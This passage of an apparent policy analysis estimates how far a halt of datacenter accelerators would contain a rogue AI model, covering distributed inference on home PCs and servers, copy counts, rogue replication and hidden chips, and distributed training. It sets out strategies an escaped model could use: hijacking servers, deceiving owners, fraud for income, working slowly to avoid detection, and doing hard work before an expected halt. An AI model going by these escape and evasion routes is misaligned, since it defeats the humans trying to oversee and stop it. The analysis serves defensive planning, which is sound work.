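The published tests all had willing participants, and most used smaller models than the example model. In the real-world test of Petals, 14 servers in Europe and North America ran BLOOM on a mix of gaming and workstation GPUs. Li and colleagues used a Mac, a laptop, a desktop and a phone. Their combined memory was too small for the model, so the devices read part of it from their drives. Running the model on the desktop alone took 10 seconds per token.

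Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested a much more expensive home system of four Mac Studios connected directly by cables. The system, worth almost $40,000, ran Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same proportions as the example model. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* gives the exact speeds.

| Model | Machines | Writing speed (tokens/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
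| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 servers on two continents | 0.83 | Borzunov and colleagues |
| Llama, 70 billion | Four home devices on Wi-Fi | 1.5, or 2.3 with speculative decoding | Li and colleagues |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | Three GPUs in the US and Canada | 3.4 per request, 108 in total | Chen, Duan and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | Four Mac Studios with direct cables | 28.3 | AppleInsider |

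The Macs were so fast because their cables let them split the model within layers. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that Kimi K2 ran at 25 tokens per second with the low-delay connection and 5 with a standard one. According to MindStudio, four Mac Studios also ran the newer and larger Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, at 14.7 tokens per second. But the machines in such a cluster have to be in one room, so it is closer to a small private server than to a network of strangers' PCs.

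The closest internet-wide test to the example model was a June 2025 project by the company Prime Intellect. Anyone could contribute hardware, from a gaming GPU to a datacenter cluster, according to its *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025). The project split the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1-0528 by layers and used it to write examples of reasoning. *SYNTHETIC-2 Release*, also by Prime Intellect, reports that more than 1,250 GPUs joined within three days and that the project produced four million examples. Some of those GPUs were H200s, datacenter accelerators that would stop in a full halt. The work was also ideal for a chain of machines because the examples did not depend on one another.

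Researchers are also adapting the method to weaker machines. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes a system that splits models by layers across PCs that have only Intel's built-in graphics.

### When a machine drops out

A chain stops as soon as one of its machines does. If each of ten PCs is online 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are online together only 35% of the time. For 25 PCs, it's 7%. *GhostServe* (2026) notes that a single failed device can also halt a model running on several servers in a datacenter. But home PCs drop out far more often, because their owners switch them off, restart them or use them for games.

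Spare machines solve much of this. With three PCs for each block of layers, a complete chain of ten blocks would be available about 99% of the time, but running one copy of the model would take 30 PCs.

The spare also needs the missing part of the cache. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a record of everything it has sent to each block. If a server disappears, the software finds another with the same layers and sends it that record, which the new server uses to recalculate only the lost part. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a small version of BLOOM. When one transfer in 1,000 failed, the speed over 1,024 tokens fell from 10.7 tokens per second to 7.8. A standard program that restarted after each failure ran at 0.48 tokens per second.

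*Parallax*, a system by Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), also adjusts to machines that come and go. It gives a new GPU the layers with the least capacity. If a departure leaves some layers without any machine, it reassigns all the layers, and the affected GPUs have to load new weights. A PC that had to download its 50 GB share first would need more than an hour at 100 megabits per second. Where possible, Parallax runs several short chains of nearby machines in parallel instead of one long chain. Tong and colleagues tested it on seven gaming GPUs in separate datacenters, with about 10 milliseconds of network delay between them. Those machines are much steadier than home PCs.

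### How much scattered hardware people have gathered

Volunteer computing gives some idea of how many machines a project can attract. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, grew rapidly at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 it had more than 400,000 volunteers, according to TweakTown. Shilov (2020) reports in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* that it then passed 1.5 quintillion operations per second, ten times the speed of the fastest supercomputer. That total counts every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days, so they may not all have been running at once.

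World Community Grid's *By project* lists about 820,000 members and 7.7 million devices as of February 2026, but these are cumulative totals since the project began in 2004.

Folding@home's record speed was very high for its time but is low compared with today's datacenters. It equals the peak speed of about 1,500 H100s at 16-bit precision, or roughly 22,000 at the 32-bit precision more typical of such simulations. By the end of 2025, the equivalent of 15 million H100s had been sold.

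Few volunteers' machines would suit a large model, either. If Folding@home's 400,000 volunteers had the same hardware as Steam's users in 2025, about 16,000 would have at least 64 GB of main memory. That is enough for about 530 chains, each running one copy of the model with two spare machines for every block. About 530 ordinary servers with 768 GB of memory each could run as many copies several times faster, without splitting the model across the internet.

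These projects also had an easier job than a rogue model would. Each volunteer's computer worked on its own piece of the problem for hours and could go offline without holding up the others. The projects could also ask the public for help, whereas a rogue model would have to rent machines, take them over or deceive their owners.

Owners whose machines were used without permission could notice in several ways. The weights would fill most of a 64 GB PC's memory and slow down other programs. A busy gaming GPU can draw 300 to 600 watts, enough to make its fans loud and raise the electricity bill. Network traffic is modest while the model generates text, but it goes to the same few addresses for hours, and long inputs produce bursts of more than a gigabyte. An investigator who found one machine could see which others it exchanged data with and follow the chain.

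Defenders could also sabotage a chain from the inside. Any machine in it can alter the numbers it passes on, and wrong numbers early in the chain would spoil everything computed after them. Prime Intellect checked its contributors' work for this reason.

### Separate copies instead of a chain

A large mixture-of-experts model can also run very slowly on one small machine if the software reads the experts it needs from the storage drive for each token. Willison mentions a user who ran Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 GB of memory. A post on Hugging Face describes running the larger Kimi K3 on a laptop with 64 GB of memory, at about 0.33 tokens per second.

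A fast drive reads about 7 GB/s, so the example model would generate roughly 0.4 tokens per second this way. Ten PCs working separately would together generate about 4 tokens per second, compared with 1.5 for one request on the chain. Each PC would need 500 GB of free storage, but if one went offline, the others would keep working.

Small models also avoid the speed problem. Twenty-five gaming GPUs with 24 GB of memory each could hold one copy of the example model, which would write less than one token per second. The same GPUs could instead hold 25 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, each writing tens of tokens per second. The copies would not need to exchange data for every token, and someone who found one would not necessarily find the rest. *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026) describes a network of this general kind, in which any of several machines can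 handle a request. If a machine crashes, its cache is lost, but another machine can restart the request.

Small models are weak at long command-line tasks, so a rogue model could combine the two approaches, using small copies for most of the work and sending difficult decisions to a large one. At 1.5 tokens per second, the chain would take about 11 minutes to produce a 1,000-token answer.

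## What a rogue model loses when datacenter accelerators stop

The strongest argument for a chip halt is that a model that survives it may no longer be dangerous. People fear rogue AI because it could outpace its opponents, run as an enormous number of copies and do highly skilled work. A copy on a company's database server is slow and one of few. The halt reduces speed, the number of copies and ability by very different amounts.

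### Speed

Suppose a task requires a model to write 1 million tokens of reasoning and commands. This takes 2.8 hours at 100 tokens per second, a plausible speed on accelerators. It takes 28 hours on a CPU server at 10 tokens per second, and nearly eight days on a chain of home PCs at 1.5 tokens per second.

An agent also has to read the results of its commands. In Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, the median rate was 875 new tokens read for every 214 written. At that rate, an agent that writes 1 million tokens makes about 4,700 calls and reads 4.1 million new tokens. A CPU that does 2 trillion operations per second would take 36 hours to do the reading, for a total of 64 hours including the writing. With Intel's AMX matrix units at their best measured rate, the total would be about 31 hours.

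Some tasks slow down less than this because agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, websites to load or people to reply. Suppose an agent running on accelerators spends half its time writing and half waiting. If its writing becomes ten times slower and the waiting stays the same, the whole task takes 5.5 times as long.

Extra copies can make up for lost speed only in work that they can divide, such as searching a thousand servers for weaknesses.

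The loss of speed matters most when somebody is trying to stop the model. OpenAI allows up to an hour for its monitoring system to raise an alert and for staff to rule out a false alarm. Not counting the time commands take to run, a copy on accelerators could issue nearly 1,600 commands of median length in that hour, compared with about 73 for a copy on the slower CPU.

### Number of copies

The number of copies a rogue model can run falls much further than the speed of each copy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts the world's accelerators into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Datacenters need a few months to install new chips, so 12 to 16 million were probably running. The 20 million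 sold is more than the 15 million used in the earlier comparison with gaming GPUs, so consumer hardware's share is even smaller than that comparison showed.

The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that pace holds, total sales will reach the equivalent of roughly 50 million H100s by the end of 2026.

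Many copies of a model can share one set of weights, so dividing the number of chips by the seven H100s needed to hold the example model would badly underestimate the number of copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) offers a better starting point. It estimates how much text the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have generated at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits. These 3.4 million chips had about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

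Epoch calculated how long the chips would take to do the arithmetic and how long to move the data, and took the longer of the two times. It then adjusted the result to fit 111 real test runs, in which chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. Each user had to receive at least 35 tokens per second, so dividing the total output by 35 gives the largest number of copies that could run at once:

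| Input read for every 1,000 tokens written | Total output (tokens/s) | Copies at 35 tokens/s each |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | About 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | About 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | About 14 million |

The last row is closest to an agent with a long history, but 14 million is probably too low. Epoch's calculation assumes the chips read all 128,000 tokens from scratch, whereas real agents take most of their history from a cache. A test by Artificial Analysis replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt of power. Forkast reports that, with caching allowed, Nvidia's GB300 system ran 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each. At that density, a one-gigawatt datacenter could run more than 90 million agents, though this depends heavily on the size of the model.

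Capacity has also grown since the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected it to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, and a later entry in its *Data Insights* puts recent growth in capacity for agents at 4.6-fold a year. At those rates, the 14 million copies would become roughly 50 to 65 million by the end of 2026.

A rogue model is unlikely to control every accelerator in the world. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the H100 equivalents running worldwide. If OpenAI's chips were as efficient as the Blackwell chips in Epoch's calculation, they could have run about 3 million copies of the example model with long histories.

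After a full halt, the model would depend on the servers and PCs counted earlier:

| Hardware still working | Copies of the example model | Writing speed of each (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Every server with enough memory | At least 2.5 million | About 10 |
| 1% of those servers | 25,000 | About 10 |
| Every home PC with 64 GB, in chains with spares | 170,000 to 670,000 | About 1.5 |

The first and last rows are upper limits that no rogue model could approach, because the owners of nearly all these machines are using them. Even 1% of the servers, or 25,000, would be a lot to take over, since the weights would take up 500 GB of memory on each one and some administrators would notice. Together, these servers would generate 250,000 tokens per second, about 1/400 as many as the 3 million copies on OpenAI's accelerators.

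The difference is greater for reading. Nvidia packs 72 Blackwell chips into one rack, which can do 720 quadrillion operations per second at 4-bit precision. At 65% of that peak, one rack does as much arithmetic as 234,000 CPUs without AMX or 22,000 with it. So 25,000 stolen servers could read new text about as fast as one rack if they all had AMX, and about a tenth as fast if none did.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. By Epoch's figures for long histories, three racks of accelerators could run that many agents at 35 tokens per second each. Without accelerators, 700 agents running the example model would need about 700 large servers, each with its own copy of the weights, and would run at less than a third of that speed.

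### Ability

If the whole model fits on its new machine at the same precision, its knowledge and the quality of its decisions don't change. But it can generate fewer tokens before a deadline, and agents generally do better with more tokens. A model too large for the machines it can reach would also lose whatever ability quantization or distillation removes.

In early 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured how a model's token budget affects its hacking performance. It gave seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, a simulated company network to attack. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 14 hours. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

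Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same amount of progress. A model working to a fixed deadline at a tenth of the speed would therefore lose one such increment, which is far less than nine-tenths of its ability. The choice of model mattered more. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Claude Mythos Preview, which the institute tested soon afterwards, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens.

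A budget of 100 million tokens sounds out of reach for a CPU, but most of an agent's tokens come from its cache. If the budget counts cached text and the calls resemble those in the coding sessions, it covers about 830 calls. The model's share of the work would then take:

- about half an hour on accelerators;
- 11 hours on a CPU that does 2 trillion operations per second and writes 10 tokens per second;
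- 54 hours at the speeds a 16-core server CPU reached with a long input.

So the halt would slow a very fast attack to one that takes from half a day to more than two days. That would give a security team watching its network useful extra time to respond. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and many real networks have nobody watching at night or over a weekend.

A model can also use more computing to improve its results by making repeated attempts. In 2025, Boyi Wei and colleagues at Princeton University gave a hacking agent, built on an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, eight hours on one H100. Methods such as trying again and refining the agent's instructions raised its success on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% over the baseline. That much computing would still be available after datacenter accelerators stopped, because an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics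 card, has about half the memory bandwidth of an H100 and could probably do the same work in a day.

Very hard problems, however, may take more attempts than the surviving hardware can make in time. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A model that can make 700 attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, but with 70 attempts its chance is only 7%. A halt therefore reduces a model's ability most on problems that take a very large number of attempts.

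### Could rogue copies multiply?

A few surviving copies would matter more if they could earn money and obtain more hardware. In 2024, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale. As a possible source of income, it considered business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a manager or supplier to get a company to send them money. METR estimated that rogue agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of this market.

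They could spend the money on accelerators through shell companies, or buy gaming GPUs from ordinary shops. At $2 to $3 per hour, $200 million would rent roughly 8,000 to 11,000 H100s for a year, enough for more than 1,000 eight-chip servers. But those chips would provide less than 0.1% of the computing power that was running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year.

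METR also thought that agents could spread their hardware over many hidden clusters and use well-known methods to stay anonymous, and that this would make it impractical to find and shut down most of them. A full halt stops the accelerators in these clusters by assumption, but a real halt would probably miss many of them.

METR has since given rogue replication less priority and concentrated on AI companies' own systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on the industry-wide risk of losing control of AI, autonomy and automated AI research, and how well monitoring works. METR's 2026 assessment of rogue deployments has the same focus. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, one reason agents might attempt a rogue deployment is that developers train models to solve problems by any means available, and more computing power helps with that.

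This order of priorities makes sense if a rogue model's danger comes from scale. An agent inside a leading company is already next to a large share of the world's best chips, and people may give it sensitive work, such as developing its successor. An escaped agent has to pay for its hardware and hide it.

AI safety researchers have argued about how much hardware escaped agents could get. Those who doubt the threat think such agents would operate at the margins of society, constantly evading detection. The agents might make money from crime, but authorities could make it hard to spend it on large amounts of computing. The more copies they ran, the easier they would be to find. They would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models, with far fewer chips.

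Others reply that many of the accelerators and gaming GPUs already in circulation are untracked, and that some providers rent out servers without checking who the customer is. Agents could recruit people to buy GPUs in shops, route deliveries through intermediaries or set up fake AI start-ups. Even if the United States and its allies tightened their rules, some other country might not. The agents could keep their servers in office buildings and split into dozens or hundreds of independent cells. Governments have found insurgent groups and hacker networks with that structure very hard to eliminate.

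Those who expect rogue agents to survive accept that governments could keep the agents away from most of the world's accelerators, and that the agents' position would probably worsen over time. They don't claim that the agents would hold 5% or more of the supply. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a small share is enough to do serious damage.

At the end of 2025, 5% of the running accelerators would have equaled about 800,000 H100s, nearly half of what OpenAI had. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, they would draw about 0.9 gigawatts, the output of a large power station, so hiding them all in one place would be nearly impossible. A cluster of eight chips would use little more electricity than a home car charger, but 100,000 such clusters would be needed.

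Chip smuggling shows that people can hide large numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's total sales. A rogue model would find hiding chips much harder, because smugglers had human staff, established companies and customers who could install the chips openly. Still, it could conceivably hide a share of about 1% if it had several years and human help.

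Chips in different places could also work together. A model with 10 trillion parameters, for example, could be split by layers across 20 servers with eight H100s each. If each token requires sending 32 KB between servers, an ordinary datacenter connection of 1 gigabyte per second can carry about 30,000 tokens per second. At half that rate, the group could run about 430 copies at 35 tokens per second each. A halt that missed 160 accelerators could leave a very large model running at nearly full speed.

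A halt also weakens the sceptics' argument that rogue agents are unlikely to keep up with companies that have a thousand times more hardware, because a full halt stops those companies' hardware too. If governments paused AI development for years, rogue agents with a few hidden accelerators could keep improving while everyone else was stopped. The sceptics answer that governments able to organise such a pause could also cut off most of the rogue agents' computing. That would reduce the danger, but finding hidden clusters is harder than ordering known companies to stop.

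### Harms that need computing power and harms that don't

The value of a halt depends on what the model is trying to do:

| Harm | What the model needs | Effect of a full halt |
|---|---|---|
| Outpacing security teams on hundreds of networks | Many fast copies | Large |
| Running a research programme to improve itself | Many copies, and accelerators for experiments | Very large |
| Defrauding millions of people | Many copies, but not fast ones | Large, because few copies remain |
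| Persuading one person over several weeks | One copy | Small |
| Keeping stolen passwords for later use | Storage | None |
| Carrying out one prepared act, such as deleting a hospital's backups | A few commands and working access | Almost none |

Any AI research the model was doing would suffer most, because experiments would have to run on gaming GPUs or wait for the accelerators to come back. The surviving copies could still read papers and write code. A CPU server writing 10 tokens per second produces 864,000 tokens a day, and Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about 1 million tokens of AI output per day. So 25,000 of these servers could write about as much as AI writes for 22,000 Meta employees.

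Persuasion needs hardly any computing power. A 300-word message is about 400 tokens, which the CPU server can write in 40 seconds, and the recipient may take hours to answer. One copy of the model could keep up several such conversations at once. If it already has private information about a recipient, perhaps from stolen emails, it would still have that information after the halt.

Waiting takes even less computing power, because a small program can watch for the right moment and then start the model. Working slowly may help an intruder, because a few commands a day are harder to pick out from ordinary activity than hundreds a minute.

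The timing of the halt matters because finding an unknown security flaw may take thousands of attempts on fast hardware, while the finished attack is a short program that can run on an ordinary computer. A model that expected a halt could do the demanding work first and save the simple steps for afterwards. Stopping the accelerators would keep it from finding more flaws, but it could still use the ones it had already found.

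### Defenders lose their AI too

A full halt would also stop the AI that companies use to defend themselves, including the model that monitors OpenAI's agents. Security teams use AI to search activity logs, find flaws in their software and write patches. After a halt, many would have to do this work by hand while also looking for the rogue model.

Searching logs mostly means reading, which CPUs do especially slowly. The example model could read 1 million tokens of logs in under three minutes on an H100-class accelerator, not counting the computation for attention. On a CPU without AMX, it would take nearly nine hours. A smaller model that uses 3 billion parameters per token could do it in about 50 minutes on the same CPU, but might miss more.

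Defenders could legally use many more ordinary servers than a rogue model could steal, and they wouldn't have to hide. They could also download open-weight models and test them on CPUs before the accelerators stopped. If they didn't, the rogue model might be running on ordinary servers before their own models were.

### Using the time to find the copies

In a two-week halt, a copy running at a tenth of its former speed would do about as much work as it used to do in a day and a half. The halt therefore sets the model back about twelve and a half days, which gives investigators that much more time to find and remove the copies. If they don't, the model resumes at full speed when the accelerators come back, and everyone else has gone two weeks without AI.

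The halt could make an active copy easier to find. The example model would probably run on servers with very large memories. Cloud providers could look for new customers who rented such machines just before or after the halt, and for existing customers whose usage suddenly jumped. Companies could check their own servers for an unfamiliar program that fills 500 GB of memory and keeps the processor busy for hours.

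A copy that isn't running uses no memory or processor time, so investigators would have to search storage drives for its weights, which may be encrypted or in pieces.

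## Whether a halt prevents new training more than it contains existing models

A surviving copy of the example model can run on a single server with a large memory, but training such a model takes thousands of accelerators. People who want governments to be able to halt AI therefore often expect a halt to be better at preventing new models than at containing existing ones.

### How much more computation training takes

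Training begins with the same calculation as running a model, called the forward pass, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. The software then compares the model's prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI. Training therefore takes about six operations per active parameter per token, three times as many as running the model.

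Training the example model takes 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. With the same number of operations, the model could generate 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it trained on. One copy running at 20 tokens per second, about what a CPU server with a workstation GPU has achieved, would need 71,000 years to generate that many.

About 2,700 accelerators, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, could do the training in a month. A single large gaming GPU, performing 50 trillion, would take about 1,800 years.

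Training also needs far more memory than running a model. In a common setup, the software keeps about 16 bytes for every parameter, to store the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. That comes to 16,000 GB for the example model, compared with the 500 GB file that a surviving copy loads. Storing those 16,000 GB would alone fill the memory of 200 H100s.

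The 71,000 years apply to one copy. A million copies, each writing 20 tokens per second, would write the same 45 trillion tokens in 26 days. OpenAI used about as much computing for inference as for research and training combined in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A halt would therefore disrupt a company's service to a billion users about as much as its training, but it would hardly affect the few copies that don't need a datacenter full of accelerators.

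### The size of recent training runs

The example model is small by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models have probably passed Grok 4. Working from what is known about Anthropic's hardware, the commentator Nesov guesses in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the main training phase of the company's Mythos 5 used 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

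The last column of the table shows how many accelerators it would take to do the work in three months at 400 trillion operations per second each:

| Model | Training operations | Compared with the example model | Accelerators for three months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 900 | Calculated above |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7 times | 6,700 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 13 times | 12,000 | Epoch AI |
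| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 170 times | 160,000 | Epoch AI |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 450 times | 410,000 | Nesov |

Companies can halve the number of chips they need by training in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. *My picture of the present in AI* calculates that 200,000 H100s training this way for three months, at 40% of their peak speed, would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are much faster than H100s. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that the next run might use 400,000, according to the Chinese gaming site 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026).

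These figures cover only the final run that produces a model. Before that run, a company tries out ideas on smaller models, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before selling shares. Developing a new model therefore takes roughly four to ten times as much computing as the final run alone, and a full halt would stop all of it.

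A group that copies a known recipe can skip many of those experiments, so Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and with only three companies the evidence is inconclusive. But anyone who tried to train a model in secret after a halt would start with everything developers had published before the halt.

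### Why large training runs are exposed

In the usual training method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of a batch of text. The chips then combine their corrections, update the weights and start on the next batch. They have to do this several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the news site Transformer. Every chip waits for the slowest, so cutting off one part of the cluster interrupts the whole run. Copies of a finished model run independently, so any copy the halt misses keeps running.

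The need for fast connections is also why companies have put their chips in the same place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes single large datacentres as an attractive target for regulation because they are easy to detect and few organisations have them. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Five companies held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

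Companies may spread future training runs over several sites because no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. That would make the run harder to stop by cutting power in one district, but the sites would still be huge, one company would control them and the fibre-optic cables between them, and a full halt would stop them all.

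Even a successful halt only postpones a training run, because engineers regularly save the weights in case hardware fails and can resume from the last saved version. A two-week halt would delay the new model by about two weeks. The saved version is already a working model, though less capable than the finished one would be, and anyone who took the file could run it.

A real halt could also miss enough chips to train a model of the example's size. Training it in a month would take 2,700 accelerators, about 0.02% of those running at the end of 2025. They would draw around 3 megawatts, the load of a small datacenter, and somebody could plausibly hide them. Hiding the 160,000 accelerators needed to repeat Grok 4's training in three months would be much harder, because they would draw about 180 megawatts.

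### When training consists mostly of running the model

The ratio of 6 to 2 describes the main phase of training, in which the model learns from text that already exists. Since 2024 developers have done much more reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data. A typical round works like this:

1. The model writes many attempts at the same problem, such as a mathematics question or a programming task.
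2. A program scores each attempt, for example by checking the answer or running the code.
3. The software adjusts the weights so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The updated model writes the next set of attempts.

Step 1 is ordinary inference, and it takes up most of the chips' time because tokens must be generated one after another. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), xAI reportedly used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for the main phase of training Grok 4.

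This matters for a halt because machines can write the attempts separately. They don't have to exchange corrections several times a second, and they can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, this way, with more than 800 machines taking part over the internet. Epoch AI reports that the machines writing attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the weights. This was partly because the system discarded every group of attempts that offered nothing to learn from, such as those where all the attempts scored the same.

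Reinforcement learning could partly continue under a full halt. A small model could generate its attempts at tasks on gaming GPUs, and a few well-connected machines could update it. For a model with a trillion parameters, generating the attempts would be the obstacle, because one CPU server would produce under a million tokens a day and a useful round of training can need billions.

Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, describes a more ambitious version, called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers without the long thinking, and then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, choosing its moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations. It then learned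 to predict those moves. After 40 days and 29 million games, it reached a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without any search, it still reached 3,055, the level of a professional.

Ord doubts whether this will work as well for language models. Nobody had shown it on that scale when he wrote, and the gains may run out after a few rounds. If it does work, a government could no longer restrict training simply by banning everything except inference. Inspectors would have to find out whether the text a datacenter generates is for customers or for training the next model.

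### Longer reasoning as a substitute for training

Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it write more before it answers. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in the computation used for answering can improve results as much as a threefold to tenfold increase in the main phase of training. The gains often level off after a few further tenfold increases, although developers have kept finding ways to go further. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation on a task as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

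This weakens rules based on training computation. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and California's law sets its limit at 10²⁶. Ord describes a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ because it uses 10,000 times as much computation when it runs. The example model, at 2.9 × 10²⁴, would be below both limits, so a halt that only stopped training above either limit would not affect it.

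A halt contains an existing model more effectively if the model has to reason at length to perform well. If a model needs a hundred times as much text to reach a given level of performance, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies at that level. Ord concludes that stealing a model's weights becomes somewhat less useful, because the thief still has to pay for the chips to run it. A rogue copy on an ordinary server would also need enough computing power to run. If a problem takes 100 million tokens of reasoning, a CPU writing 10 tokens per second needs almost four months.

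Ord makes an exception for someone who wants only a few very good answers, such as instructions for a biological weapon. That person can spend a lot on each answer, so longer reasoning can bring more models to a dangerous level. After a halt, such a user might just wait longer for each answer.

### Training over the internet

A halt aimed at datacenters would prevent much less new training if people could train large models on scattered machines. The basic difficulty is upload speed, which is about 60 megabits per second for a typical home. Epoch AI calculated how long machines with that connection would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, in the usual way. Exchanging the corrections to the model after each batch would take about 8 days. The run needs about 235,000 batches, so it would last about 5,000 years.

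In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, a method that avoids most of these exchanges. Each participant trains its own copy of the model on up to 500 batches before the participants combine their changes. This cuts the traffic by a factor of 500, and the resulting model is only slightly worse. Later versions also round the changes to 8 or 4 bits, send only the largest ones, or send one part of the model while the chips keep working on the rest.

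DiLoCo becomes less efficient with more participants. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a single datacenter to train an equally good model.

Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. The participants alternated between training separately for about 38 minutes and exchanging their changes to the model for 7 minutes. The run took 6 × 10²² operations, about 2% of what the example model needs. INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, similar to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in a datacenter around the same time. The best model of March 2025 scored 144.6.

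The largest training runs over the internet that Epoch AI had found by December 2025 used up to ten times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, but still about 1,000 times less than frontier runs. Covenant AI was then training a 72-billion-parameter model on Templar, the largest active network. Templar's machines did about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, about 1/300 of what a leading datacenter could do. At that speed, they would take 37 days to do as much arithmetic as training the example model required.

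The computation used for training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year, and that used for frontier training about fivefold. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030, mainly because the projects would have to obtain so many chips. It considers Folding@home and Bitcoin as precedents for gathering hardware on a large scale. At its peak, Folding@home could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, as much as GPT-4's training took. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and that much money would buy enough AI hardware for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

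A full halt makes distributed training much harder, because it stops most of the hardware these projects use. DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, INTELLECT-1 needed 160 GB of memory, more than any gaming card has, and its contributors used servers with datacenter GPUs. To include home computers, projects have to split the model between them. Pluralis Research has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters this way through a volunteer network, compressing the results that pass between machines by up to 100 times. Splitting becomes more practical as models grow, because making a layer twice as wide quadruples the computation but only doubles the data that the machines exchange.

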